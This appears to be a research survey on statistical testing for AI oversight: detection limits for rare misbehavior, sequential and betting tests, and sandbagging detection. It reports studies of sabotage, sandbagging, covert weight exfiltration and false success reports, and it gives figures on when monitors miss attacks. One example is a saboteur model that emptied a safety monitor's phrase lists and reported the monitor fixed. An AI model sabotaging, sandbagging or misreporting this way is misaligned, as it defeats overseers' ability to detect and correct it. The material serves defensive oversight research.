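Text with a partly erased watermark poses the same problem, because some tokens still carry the signal and the rest are noise. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard detector, which adds up token scores, on 400-token texts from a small model. It detected 87.8% of the unedited texts. Replacing 5% of the tokens with synonyms lowered this to 64.7%, and replacing the 5% with the strongest signal lowered it to 30.2%. The paper also proves that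 adding up scores cannot detect some faint watermarks that other tests can. One of those tests, a relative of higher criticism, does not require knowing how much of the text was edited.

*An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) makes a similar distinction for text without a watermark. Its method computes a p-value for each sentence and pools the p-values. Long documents written entirely by a model are fairly easy to separate from documents by other writers, but it is much harder to find a few sentences by another writer in a document mostly written by a model.

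### What can be detected and what can be identified

If misbehavior is rare enough and faint enough, no way of combining the scores will find it. The mathematician Ingster was the first to prove where that limit lies, and Donoho and Jin showed that higher criticism reaches it. They describe rarity by a number β and signal strength by a number r:

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r log n)

At β = 1/2 there are about √n guilty transcripts, and at β = 1 there is about one. At r = 1 a typical guilty transcript scores about as high as the highest innocent one. Reliable detection is possible if r is greater than

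r*(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

r*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

Above this boundary, a test can make both the chance of a false accusation and the chance of a miss approach zero as n grows. Below it, the two chances add up to nearly 1 for every test, which is no better than accusing at random without reading the transcripts. When β is below 1/2, there are so many guilty transcripts that a test can detect even a very small gap.

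Looking only at the highest score works as well as any method when β is at least 3/4, which means that about 30 or fewer transcripts in a million contain misbehavior. When more transcripts contain misbehavior but the evidence in each is weaker, higher criticism can detect misbehavior that the highest score misses. Fisher's method, a classical way of combining p-values, fails for all β from 1/2 to 1.

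Identifying the guilty transcripts takes a much stronger signal than detecting that some exist. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, show that when r is between r*(β) and β, a test can establish that guilty items are present, but any attempt to pick them out makes about as many mistakes as there are guilty items. Above β it becomes possible to find most of them, and above (1 + √(1 − β))² all of them. For a million transcripts, these limits correspond to the following gaps, in standard deviations:

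| Guilty transcripts in a million | Gap needed to detect that some exist | Gap needed to identify most | Gap needed to identify all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.4 |

The simulated example falls in the range where an overseer can detect misbehavior but can't identify most of the episodes responsible. A transcript is more likely guilty than innocent only if its score exceeds about 4.4. Only about 9 of the 1,000 guilty transcripts score that high, as do about 5 innocent ones. The overseer could therefore be confident that the model misbehaves and still be unable to identify 99% of the guilty episodes. This evidence would justify withdrawing the model, but it wouldn't show which of the model's code changes to undo.

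Collecting more transcripts does eventually make any fixed gap detectable. For a given monitor and misbehavior rate, the first line of the boundary can be rearranged as

n > 1 / (ε² e^(μ²))

At a misbehavior rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives about 370,000 transcripts for a gap of 1 and about 18,000 for a gap of 2. A better monitor greatly reduces the number of transcripts needed, because that number falls exponentially with the square of the gap.

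These numbers are minimums, and a test with good power needs several times as many transcripts. The theory describes what happens as n grows without limit, and near the detection boundary, tests can approach that limit extremely slowly. In one of Donoho and Jin's examples, 1 in 100,000 of ten billion scores carries a signal. In theory the signal is strong enough to detect, but the expected excess is only 2.3 standard deviations, below the threshold of about 2.5.

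Real suspicion scores may not follow bell curves. Cai and Wu (2012) derived the boundary for much more general distributions in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* and found that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. The boundary then depends on how the likelihood ratio behaves among the highest scores of innocent transcripts. An overseer needs a very large number of innocent transcripts to estimate this part of the distribution.

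### Transcripts that repeat one another

Everything so far assumes independent episodes. Suppose instead that an overseer generates 10,000 transcripts by running an agent 100 times on each of 100 task templates. Some templates will set off the monitor more than others. For example, one might involve deleting old logs, which looks suspicious even when the user asked for it.

Statisticians call the correction used earlier for families of prompts, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect. With m = 100 transcripts per template and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, it is 10.9, so the 10,000 transcripts carry about as much information as 917 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01 would cut the effective number to about 5,000.

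Running the same templates more often barely helps. A million transcripts from the 100 templates would provide about as much evidence as 999 independent ones, and no number of repeats could raise this above 1,000. If the overseer instead wrote 1,000 templates and ran each ten times, the same total of 10,000 transcripts would provide about as much evidence as 5,300 independent ones.

Ignoring the correlation leads to false accusations. With a false alarm rate of 1%, an innocent model would get about 100 flags in 10,000 transcripts. If the flags were independent, the standard deviation would be about 10, and the overseer could accuse a model at 117 flags with a 5% risk of accusing an innocent one. With a design effect of 10.9, the standard deviation is 33, and an innocent model would reach 117 flags about 30% of the time.

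A partial remedy is to run a trusted model on the same templates and compare the two models template by template. If a template produces suspicious-looking transcripts with both models, most of its effect cancels out.

Correlation is less harmful when each score is directly related to only a few others. Jin and Ke show that the detection boundary then stays the same, although the best test has to account for those relationships. Their result does not cover 100 transcripts that all share a template.

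### The cost of searching

An overseer who finds nothing unusual overall may then check particular agents, users or kinds of task. Every extra check is another chance to find a pattern that isn't real. If the overseer tests each of 200 innocent agents at a 5% significance level, ten will fail on average, and at least one almost certainly will.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 200 agents is then tested at 0.025%, and the flag count has to be 3.48 standard deviations above expectation instead of 1.645. For the same power, this takes about three times as many transcripts per agent as an uncorrected test. Testing 10,000 agents would take about 4.5 times as many, so the number needed per agent grows slowly as agents are added.

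Dividing the data among agents has a larger effect on the number of transcripts needed. In the example with a 1% false alarm rate, testing each of the 200 agents separately would take about 240,000 transcripts per agent, or 48 million in total. If every agent runs the same model and they all misbehave at the same rate, testing them together takes 80,000. Separate tests make sense when the overseer has reason to think that only a few agents misbehave, but do so often.

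The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It is designed to keep the average share of reported findings that are false below a chosen limit, such as 10%. It suits an overseer who can investigate ten suspicious agents and accept that one of them is probably innocent.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested another approach, which uses decoys to show how large a difference chance can produce. The auditor lists yes-or-no properties of the examples, such as whether the input is long, and measures how much the error rate differs between examples with and without each property. A decoy is a property whose labels have been shuffled at random, so any difference it shows is due to chance. The paper studied ordinary mistakes, but an auditor could apply the same procedure to monitor flags.

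Suppose there are 40 real properties and 200 decoys. At some threshold, 10 of the real properties and 5 of the decoys show a large enough difference. Since 1 decoy in 40 passed, the auditor expects about one of the 40 real properties to pass by chance, and so estimates that 10% of the 10 findings are false. The auditor uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. Each finding must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on a separate set of examples.

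The procedure confirmed six patterns on 160 questions with a built-in difficulty. In the strongest pattern, the error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the others. The procedure confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks. In an earlier analysis, the difference for one property shrank from 36 percentage points in the first set of examples to 5 in the second, which shows why the second set matters.

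The decoys had no clear advantage over standard methods. When Repantis and colleagues removed all real patterns from the data for one benchmark, the decoy procedure still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of simulated audits, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same second check. This was partly because it used only 100 decoys for 41 properties, and a difference that chance produces occasionally may not appear in any of them. Using 1,000 decoys cut the rate of false confirmations by more than half.

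The procedure also missed most real patterns of moderate size. With 115 to 160 examples, it had less than a 4% chance of confirming a true difference of 10 percentage points. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for that chance to reach 80%. Finding no pattern in a search of this size is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

Repantis and colleagues did not test their error rates on clustered examples. Shuffling labels one example at a time would break up groups of transcripts from the same template, which can make chance differences look smaller than they are. An overseer with 100 templates should shuffle labels by whole template instead.

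### Anthropic's test on whole models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether Anthropic can reach the right verdict on a model using its own audits. The researchers trained three saboteurs from an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To make the training data, they instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, then removed the instruction and the private reasoning from the transcripts. Two other models served as benign comparisons, so the test covered five models.

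An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 different starting instructions. A human researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to judge the five models, and classified all of them correctly. The researcher put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It emptied the monitor's lists of deceptive and self-preserving phrases and reported that the service was fixed.

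The automated agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its overall reports missed the other two, whose average scores for misaligned behavior were similar to those of the benign models. But when the agent scored individual transcripts, it almost always flagged the sabotage, and the human researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The highest scores are more useful than the average when, as here, the transcripts containing sabotage are uncommon but blatant.

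The averages failed partly because the benign models sometimes misbehaved too. Treutlein and colleagues note that the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released version of Sonnet 4.5. In a separate evaluation, a grader that looked for any flaw that might indicate sabotage also flagged benign models. A grader that looked only for clear signs, such as destructive actions no mistake could explain, never flagged a benign model. With a grader like that, a single confirmed case can be enough to conclude that a model is a saboteur.

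The sample size for judging the audit is five models, however many transcripts the agent produced. Someone guessing by coin toss would classify all five correctly 3% of the time. At 95% confidence, catching three out of three saboteurs shows only that the audit catches at least 37% of such models, and clearing two out of two benign models shows only that it falsely accuses at most 78% of benign ones. Even these limits assume that the models were independent examples, but all five came from the same base model and the saboteurs' training was similar.

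The saboteurs were also easy targets, because Anthropic did not train them to hide their behavior. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Jordan and Joseph report another blind test with five models, some of which were deliberately underperforming. The auditors did much worse in that test, classifying one model correctly at first and two after they were allowed to train the models further.

If a model sabotaged its work only through actions that looked like honest mistakes, no single transcript would clearly show the sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that auditors might then have to compare average performance across many tasks, which the researchers' automated agents had not yet done effectively.

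## Testing as transcripts arrive

The tests so far require choosing the number of transcripts in advance, but overseers rarely do this. Transcripts from the audit-log agent arrive daily, and someone will check the flag count each morning and want to act as soon as it looks bad. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a similar habit among developers, who watch a reliability dashboard and ship when the number looks good enough.

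Checking an ordinary test repeatedly raises the chance of accusing an innocent model. Suppose the overseer plans a test at a 5% significance level but checks it after each tenth of the transcripts, and accuses the model the first time the count passes the 5% cutoff for that many transcripts. The chance of accusing an innocent model is then about 17%, and more checks raise it further. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who never stops checking is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

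### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that allows for a check after every observation. His sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total of the log likelihood ratio and stops when the total reaches either of two thresholds:

accuse at ln((1 − β)/α), clear at ln(β/(1 − α))

β is the chance of passing a model that misbehaves, which is 20% for a test with 80% power. At α = 5%, the thresholds are 2.77 and −1.56.

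Suppose the monitor flags 1% of an innocent model's transcripts and 2% of a guilty model's, the same rates as the two coins in the first section. Each flag then adds 0.693 to the total, and each unflagged transcript subtracts 0.0102. Five flags in the first 73 transcripts are enough to accuse the model. If none of the first 154 transcripts is flagged, the test clears the model.

The average number of transcripts is the average total at the end of the test divided by the average change per transcript. For a guilty model, the average change is the KL divergence, 0.0039. The test ends at the upper threshold 80% of the time and at the lower one 20% of the time:

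(0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56) / 0.0039 ≈ 490

An innocent model's total falls by 0.0031 per transcript on average, and the test ends at the lower threshold 95% of the time:

(0.95 × 1.56 − 0.05 × 2.77) / 0.0031 ≈ 430

A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 790 transcripts. The true sequential averages are slightly higher than these figures, because the last flag usually takes the total past the threshold. Individual runs vary a lot, and some will take more than 790 transcripts. The average is highest for a model whose flag rate is between the two hypothesized rates, at about 610 transcripts for a rate of 1.4%.

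Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates as Wald's needs a smaller sample on average under either hypothesis. Wald's test saves only a constant factor over a fixed-size test, and the number of transcripts still grows in proportion to 1/KL. In the last section's example, where sabotage raised the flag rate from 1% to 1.089%, a fixed-size test needed about 80,000 transcripts. Wald's test would need about 49,000 on average if the model sabotages and 35,000 if it doesn't.

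### Betting against innocence

An overseer watching a deployed model may never want to clear it and stop looking. Methods based on e-values suit this case because they let the test run indefinitely. They treat the test as a series of bets against the model's innocence:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each transcript, choose a bet whose average return would be at most 1 if the model were innocent.
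3. Read the transcript and multiply the wealth by the return.
4. Accuse the model if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 at α = 5%.

The likelihood ratio is a fair bet of this kind. When testing a flag rate of 1% against one of 2%, a flag doubles the wealth and an unflagged transcript multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the model's true flag rate is 1%, the average return is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. The table shows one possible run with a model whose true rate is 2%.

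| Transcripts read | Flags so far | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 300 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 11 | 14.3 |
| 600 | 13 | 21.1 |

The wealth passes 20 by the 600th transcript, and the overseer accuses the model.

Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, guarantees that if the model is innocent, the bettor's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a bettor who started with 1 and quit on reaching 20 would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, since wealth can never be negative. Fair bets can't produce an average above the starting wealth, however the bettor decides when to quit. The overseer can therefore check after every transcript indefinitely without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

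If a model's flag rate is 2%, the betting test detects it after about ln(1/α)/KL transcripts, or 770, the same as for the coins. Wald's test takes only 490 because it ends some runs early by clearing the model, but it wrongly clears a fifth of the models with that flag rate. The betting test never clears a model, and with enough transcripts it will catch every model whose flag rate is 2%.

The bets have to suit the misbehavior. If the guilty model's flag rate is only 1.3%, the bets above tend to lose wealth, and the overseer will probably never accuse it. To avoid this, the overseer can divide the starting wealth equally among several bets, each designed for a different flag rate. With ten bets, the total is always at least a tenth of what the best one would have reached alone, so the split adds at most ln 10, or about 2.3, to the evidence needed.

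*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) used a mixture of this kind to monitor agents in simulated games. In a predator–prey game, the predator was supposed to move at random but chased its prey in a share of its moves. The monitor was not given this share. Detection time grew with the inverse square of the share, so halving the share quadrupled the time. The same pattern appeared in a soccer game where the monitor was given the size of the deviation. This pattern matches the earlier result for flag counts with many false alarms, because a predator moving at random also sometimes moves toward its prey.

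That test requires a full description of the strategy the agent is supposed to follow. Gauthier and colleagues also have a test that works without one. After each round, it compares the agent's payoff with what each alternative action would have earned, and bets that one of the alternatives is better. An agent that keeps passing up a better action is not playing the equilibrium strategy that the null hypothesis assumes. This test requires the payoffs of actions the agent didn't take, and it needs a higher threshold because it tests many alternatives at once. For a coding agent, an overseer would usually have neither these payoffs nor the full strategy.

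### Models that turn bad midway

An update can change a model's behavior after months of good conduct. Suppose the audit-log agent starts sabotaging its work after 5,000 innocent transcripts. By then the bettor's wealth has typically shrunk to about 0.0000002, and it would take about 4,750 more transcripts to reach 20.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero. After each transcript, the overseer updates the total S and raises an alarm if it reaches a threshold h:

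S = max(0, S + log likelihood ratio of the transcript)

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to find where a model's reasoning becomes confident, notes that S equals the highest total from any possible starting point. The overseer therefore doesn't need to know when the model changed. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), a paper on quantum systems, explains that without the floor at zero, a test can quickly catch a change at the start but catch later ones with no limit on the delay.

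A CUSUM monitor that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so the overseer chooses how often to accept one. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on wireless transmission, states that with an alarm threshold of h, the average time between false alarms is at least about e^h, while the delay before a true alarm grows only in proportion to h. A threshold of 11.5 guarantees an average of at least about 100,000 transcripts between false alarms. If the flag rate rises from 1% to 2%, the delay is about 11.5/0.0039, or 2,900 transcripts. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 590 transcripts to the delay.

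The guarantee is very conservative for a monitor that flags so few transcripts. In a simulation with these flag rates, a threshold of about 6 would be enough to give 100,000 transcripts between false alarms, which would cut the delay to about 1,500 transcripts.

An overseer who wants to keep the 5% limit on the chance of ever accusing an innocent model can instead divide the starting wealth among bets on when the change begins. If the change could begin at any of 10,000 transcripts, each bet gets 1/10,000 of the wealth. Detection then takes about 3,100 transcripts after the change, because the bet on the correct starting point has to grow 10,000 times as much as it would if it had all the wealth.

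A better monitor can shorten the detection delay more than a better way of adding up its scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared detectors for the token where a model starts hallucinating, all set to the same average time between false alarms. Replacing a simple classifier with a stronger one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Accumulating the stronger classifier's scores with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5 tokens.

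CUSUM also counts observations, whereas many production monitors compare recent behavior with an average over a fixed number of hours. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns that those monitors can fail when agents act much faster or slower than the developer expected.

### Stopping an episode before it ends

The steps of a single episode also arrive one at a time, so a sequential test can stop an agent partway through a task. Waiting for the agent to report a problem may not work. *CURA* (2026) ran a computer-use agent on 361 tasks. The agent failed 71 of them, claimed success in 64 of those failures and never reported a failure. The researchers found no evidence of strategic deception. Their alternative to self-reports is a CUSUM monitor that tracks signs such as effort and changes on the screen.

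*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) is a method for detecting early whether an agent is heading for a wrong answer. A verifier model scores each step, and a classifier trained on past runs turns the scores so far into an estimated likelihood ratio, comparing failing runs with successful ones. If the ratio were exact, it would grow faster on average in failing runs than any other e-value. But an estimated ratio may not be a fair bet, in which case Ville's threshold of 1/α no longer guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore recorded the highest ratio reached in each of a set of successful runs, and chose a threshold that few successful runs would exceed.

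They tested the method on six sets of math problems and questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, they allowed a false alarm rate of up to 40%. The method caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly stopped 31% of successful ones. A variant of Ville's threshold caught 84% but wrongly stopped 41%, just over the limit.

A few hundred labeled runs were enough for these experiments, but an overseer of live traffic needs a much lower false alarm rate. With the paper's settings, limiting that rate to 1% requires about 765 successful runs just to set the threshold, and limiting it to 0.1% requires about 10,200; with fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

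Simpler monitors may do as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026), a workshop paper, tests monitors that raise an alarm the first time a verifier's score falls below a single calibrated threshold. It compares them with two versions of E-valuator on math solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and a small Mistral model, which got 26% right. The E-valuator monitors caught more wrong solutions, but the simpler ones raised their alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. On the Mistral model, the version of E-valuator that relies on Ville's threshold exceeded its false alarm limit when the limit was set at 5% and at 10%.

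The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of test. With a verifier trained to spot harmful text token by token, the monitors caught nearly all harmful answers. They caught fewer than 80% in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful behavior, for which the verifier was a general-purpose safety model. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the math verifier with the Mistral model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

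A short sequence of tasks may end before there is enough evidence to stop the agent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed recorded sequences of four tasks, in which agents broke the rules twice on average. One of its monitors was designed on the assumption that a good agent breaks the rules in 5% of tasks and a bad one in 50%. With those rates, each violation adds 2.3 to the running total of evidence, and the threshold is 3.0, so the monitor can't stop an agent before its second violation. The paper concludes that short deployments also need limits on what agents can access and checks on their actions.

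### Tests on a stream of outputs

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to check whether a model still behaves like an earlier version. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network finds differences between the two sets of scores in past batches and bets that those differences will continue in the next batch. It can't keep winning if the versions behave alike, so continued wins are evidence that the behavior has changed. The overseer can set a tolerance so that the test ignores small changes.

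Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least-changed versions of Llama3-8B almost 80% of the time. In a separate translation experiment, 100 prompts were nearly always enough to tell Llama3-8B from a model that translates much better.

They also measured the harm from repeated checking by running an ordinary test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, after every 25 prompts on pairs of outputs from the same model. For two of the three models, it wrongly reported a change in 2 of 24 runs. The betting test did so at most once in 24 runs for any model. These counts are too small to show a real difference between the tests, so the theory is much stronger evidence of this harm than the experiment is.

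The researchers say their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which may not appear in general testing. The test also needs a program that can score the behavior, and they say deception or sandbagging may be hard to score from a prompt and its answer.

Weak evidence from individual outputs can add up quickly if the tester knows exactly what an innocent output should look like. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) studied a hacked server that leaks a model's weights by hiding data in its choice of words. The model's owner can replay each prompt on a trusted server with the same random seed and look for tokens that differ. Small numerical differences between machines also change some tokens, so 41% to 87% of innocent responses contained at least one mismatch.

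Most innocent mismatches occur where two tokens were almost tied, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues recorded, for each of seven margins, whether a response had a mismatch at least that far from a tie. For each margin, they bet that this would happen more often than in innocent traffic. They used 125 innocent responses to choose the margins and another 125 to estimate the innocent rates. They raised an alarm when the average wealth of the seven bets reached 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, with 0.5% from the bets and 0.5% from possible errors in the estimated rates.

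When the attacker did not know the random seed, the new test took a median of 6 to 14 responses to raise an alarm, depending on the model. An earlier rule, which tests each token separately, never detected this attack and raised an alarm on every stream without an attack. The new test raised no alarms on streams without an attack, although the 1,000 streams for each model were resampled from the same limited set of responses.

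An attacker who knew the seed could choose to hide data only where tokens were nearly tied, which made the leak slower and harder to detect. At about 0.026 bits per token, the test always caught the attack on Qwen3-32B, after a median of 85 responses. It never caught a slightly faster leak within 250 responses on a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, where mismatches were more often far from a tie even without an attack. Stealing all the weights might be impractical at such slow rates, but an attacker could still send out a small secret.

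Betting remains valid even if the tester uses earlier results to choose what to test next. Zhou and colleagues relied on this property in audits that search for groups of inputs on which a model performs poorly. Their null hypothesis is that the model reaches a target accuracy on every group that makes up at least 5% of all inputs. The auditor picks a group where accuracy looks low, tests an example from it and bets that accuracy there is below the target.

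In simulations with a built-in weakness on chemistry questions, an auditor that already knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 examples. Auditors that had to search for it needed more, but they did much better than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. In a real audit of a system that extracts information from clinical notes, accuracy was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the adaptive auditor tested the weak categories much more often. Small samples are enough in these cases only because failures are common within the weak group. If an agent sabotages 1 episode in 1,000 and the auditor can't tell which tasks are affected, choosing tasks adaptively won't help.

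Zhou and colleagues also tested the opposite hypothesis, that the auditor's search will eventually find a weakness. Rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed models that did have a weakness, so how informative a pass is depends on how well the auditor searches.

### Calibration, drift and power

The 5% guarantee depends on knowing how often the monitor flags an innocent model. If the overseer bets against a false alarm rate of 1% but the true rate is 1.2%, the upper limit on the chance of ever accusing an innocent model rises from 5% to about 21%. If the true rate is 1.5%, the overseer's wealth tends to grow even when the model is innocent, so the overseer is certain to accuse it eventually.

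The usual remedy is to bet against a cautious upper estimate of the false alarm rate. An overseer needs about 6,700 innocent transcripts to show with 95% confidence that a true rate of 1% is below 1.2%. Betting against 1.2% instead of 1% raises the number of transcripts it takes to detect a guilty model from about 770 to about 1,330. The total risk of a false accusation is at most 10%, with 5% from the bets and 5% from the estimate. Calibration can therefore take several times as many transcripts as detection, although an overseer can reuse the estimate while it stays accurate.

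Small calibration sets also limit what a test can detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used a stricter confidence level for each of their seven rates. If none of 125 innocent responses has a particular kind of mismatch, their method allows for a true rate of up to 5.6% among innocent responses. An attack that causes this mismatch in 3% of responses would therefore go unnoticed, however long the test ran. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 720 innocent responses with no such mismatch.

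*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* explains that the null hypothesis has to hold for each run given all the earlier ones. Calibrating the average rate is therefore not enough if transcripts resemble one another. An innocent agent that has just set off the monitor several times on one template is likely to do so again on the next run of that template, and the bettor would profit from the repetition. The overseer can avoid this by treating all the runs of a template as a single observation. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues similarly bet once per response, so tokens within a response didn't have to be independent.

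A good estimate of the false alarm rate can also go out of date. If users start asking the agent to do more security work, the rate might rise from 1% to 1.5% even if the agent doesn't change. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that a change in the prompts or the serving software may require recalibration. But an overseer who recalibrates on the agent's own recent traffic may treat sabotage that has already begun as normal behavior.

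Running a trusted model on the same prompts, as Richter and colleagues do, is safer because a change in the prompts then affects both models. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes two other options. Weighted conformal test martingales are betting tests that explicitly account for changes in the inputs, and sequential harmful shift detection reacts only to changes that make performance worse.

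An anytime-valid test, which allows checking at any time, has less power than a fixed test on the same data. In an example from *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) with a 1% significance level, a fixed test reaches 95% power with 2,676 observations, while an anytime-valid test checked only once, at that point, has 73% power. When it can stop at any time, however, the anytime-valid test needs fewer observations on average. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) also found a loss of power at any given time, but the fixed test has this advantage only if the tester chose the right sample size in advance.

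*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows that a tester who can set the final sample size in advance can avoid even this loss. The tester plans a test with that sample size and, after each observation, calculates the chance that it will reject the null hypothesis, assuming the null hypothesis holds for the remaining observations. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) stop testing as soon as this chance is high enough.

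Suppose the overseer plans to read 790 transcripts and accuse the model if at least 14 are flagged, which would happen with an innocent model about 3% of the time. If 12 flags arrive in the first 400 transcripts, an innocent model would get at least two more in the remaining 390 about 90% of the time, and the overseer can accuse the model then. By the same reasoning as in Ville's inequality, accusing whenever this probability reaches 90% keeps the chance of accusing an innocent model to at most 3%/0.9, or about 3.5%. This test ends at 790 transcripts, so an overseer who expects to monitor a model indefinitely still needs the open-ended bets, despite their lower power at any given point.

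## How many test items sandbagging detection needs

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on an evaluation. A model might do it to hide a dangerous skill, such as hacking, from a developer. The only visible sign may be a wrong answer, and honest models also give many wrong answers, so a single answer provides almost no evidence of sandbagging.

To detect sandbagging, an overseer needs something to compare the model's answers with. The overseer can compare them with random guessing, because a model that scores much worse than chance probably knows which answers to avoid. The overseer can also test the same model under different conditions, or compare its pattern of right and wrong answers with those of honest models. A test can require from ten items to several thousand, depending on the comparison and the size of the effect.

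### Scores below chance

For decades, psychologists have used below-chance scores to catch people who fake illness. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed the suspect two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who was guessing would have a (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, chance of getting ten in a row wrong.

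The same test needs more questions when each one has more options, because a guesser is wrong more often. Evidence as strong as Tsuji's ten wrong answers in a row takes 25 with four options and 66 with ten.

A model that sandbags may still get some answers right. Distinguishing an accuracy of 15% from the 25% expected by chance takes about 100 four-option questions, at a one-sided significance level of 5% and 80% power. If the model's accuracy is 20%, the test needs about 440 questions.

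Most people who feign illness don't score that low. Laboratory tests catch 40% to 60% of them and clear about 95% of honest test-takers, according to *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019). Nearly half of those who feign mix right and wrong answers so that their score is close to chance.

Orthey and colleagues asked people to feign red-green color blindness over 100 trials, and analyzed the 73 who used this strategy of mixing right and wrong answers. When every trial looked equally hard, the number of correct answers was almost useless for detecting them (AUROC 0.53). However, people who try to look random tend to switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Counting the switches raised the AUROC to 0.69. In theory, telling 60% from 50% takes about 150 trials, but in this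 experiment the method's accuracy peaked at 50 to 70 trials.

A score above chance is harder to interpret. Bigler (2014), in *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, argues that only scores below chance are statistical proof of intent. One of Bigler's patients, with frontal lobe damage, scored 78% on a test with a pass mark of 85%. The patient may have been exaggerating, but the injury had also caused apathy, which could explain the score. Similarly, a model that scores 40% on four-option questions may be able to score 80% and be hiding it, or it may be weak. Comparing its score with chance can't distinguish between these explanations, however many questions the overseer asks.

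### Small models told to underperform

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the clinical method on three small open models. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials. When instructed to underperform deliberately, no model scored significantly below the 10% expected by chance in any subject.

The test would catch a model with a true accuracy of 6% only 47% of the time, although Cacioli describes it as having high power to detect an accuracy of 6% or less. Because there were 12 comparisons, the significance level for each was 0.083%, so the test could flag a model only if it got 29 or fewer of 500 questions right. A model with a true accuracy of 6% would average 30. Reaching 80% power at that accuracy would take about 800 questions, but more questions would not have changed the result, because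 the lowest accuracy in any combination was 15.6%.

Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. They could avoid right answers, since their accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and 3% when Cacioli told them to choose the least likely option. The third model, Llama-3-8B, did underperform, but by favoring certain answer positions. It chose option E for 32% of its answers, up from about 11% when it answered honestly, and F for another 26%. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was supposed to do badly.

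If an overseer knows how often the honest model chooses each letter, about 40 questions are enough to detect a rise as large as the one for E, even after correcting for checking all ten letters. But the overseer can't assume that an honest model uses every letter equally. Phi chose J for 19% of its honest answers, so a test that assumed 10% for each letter would, with enough questions, wrongly flag it as sandbagging.

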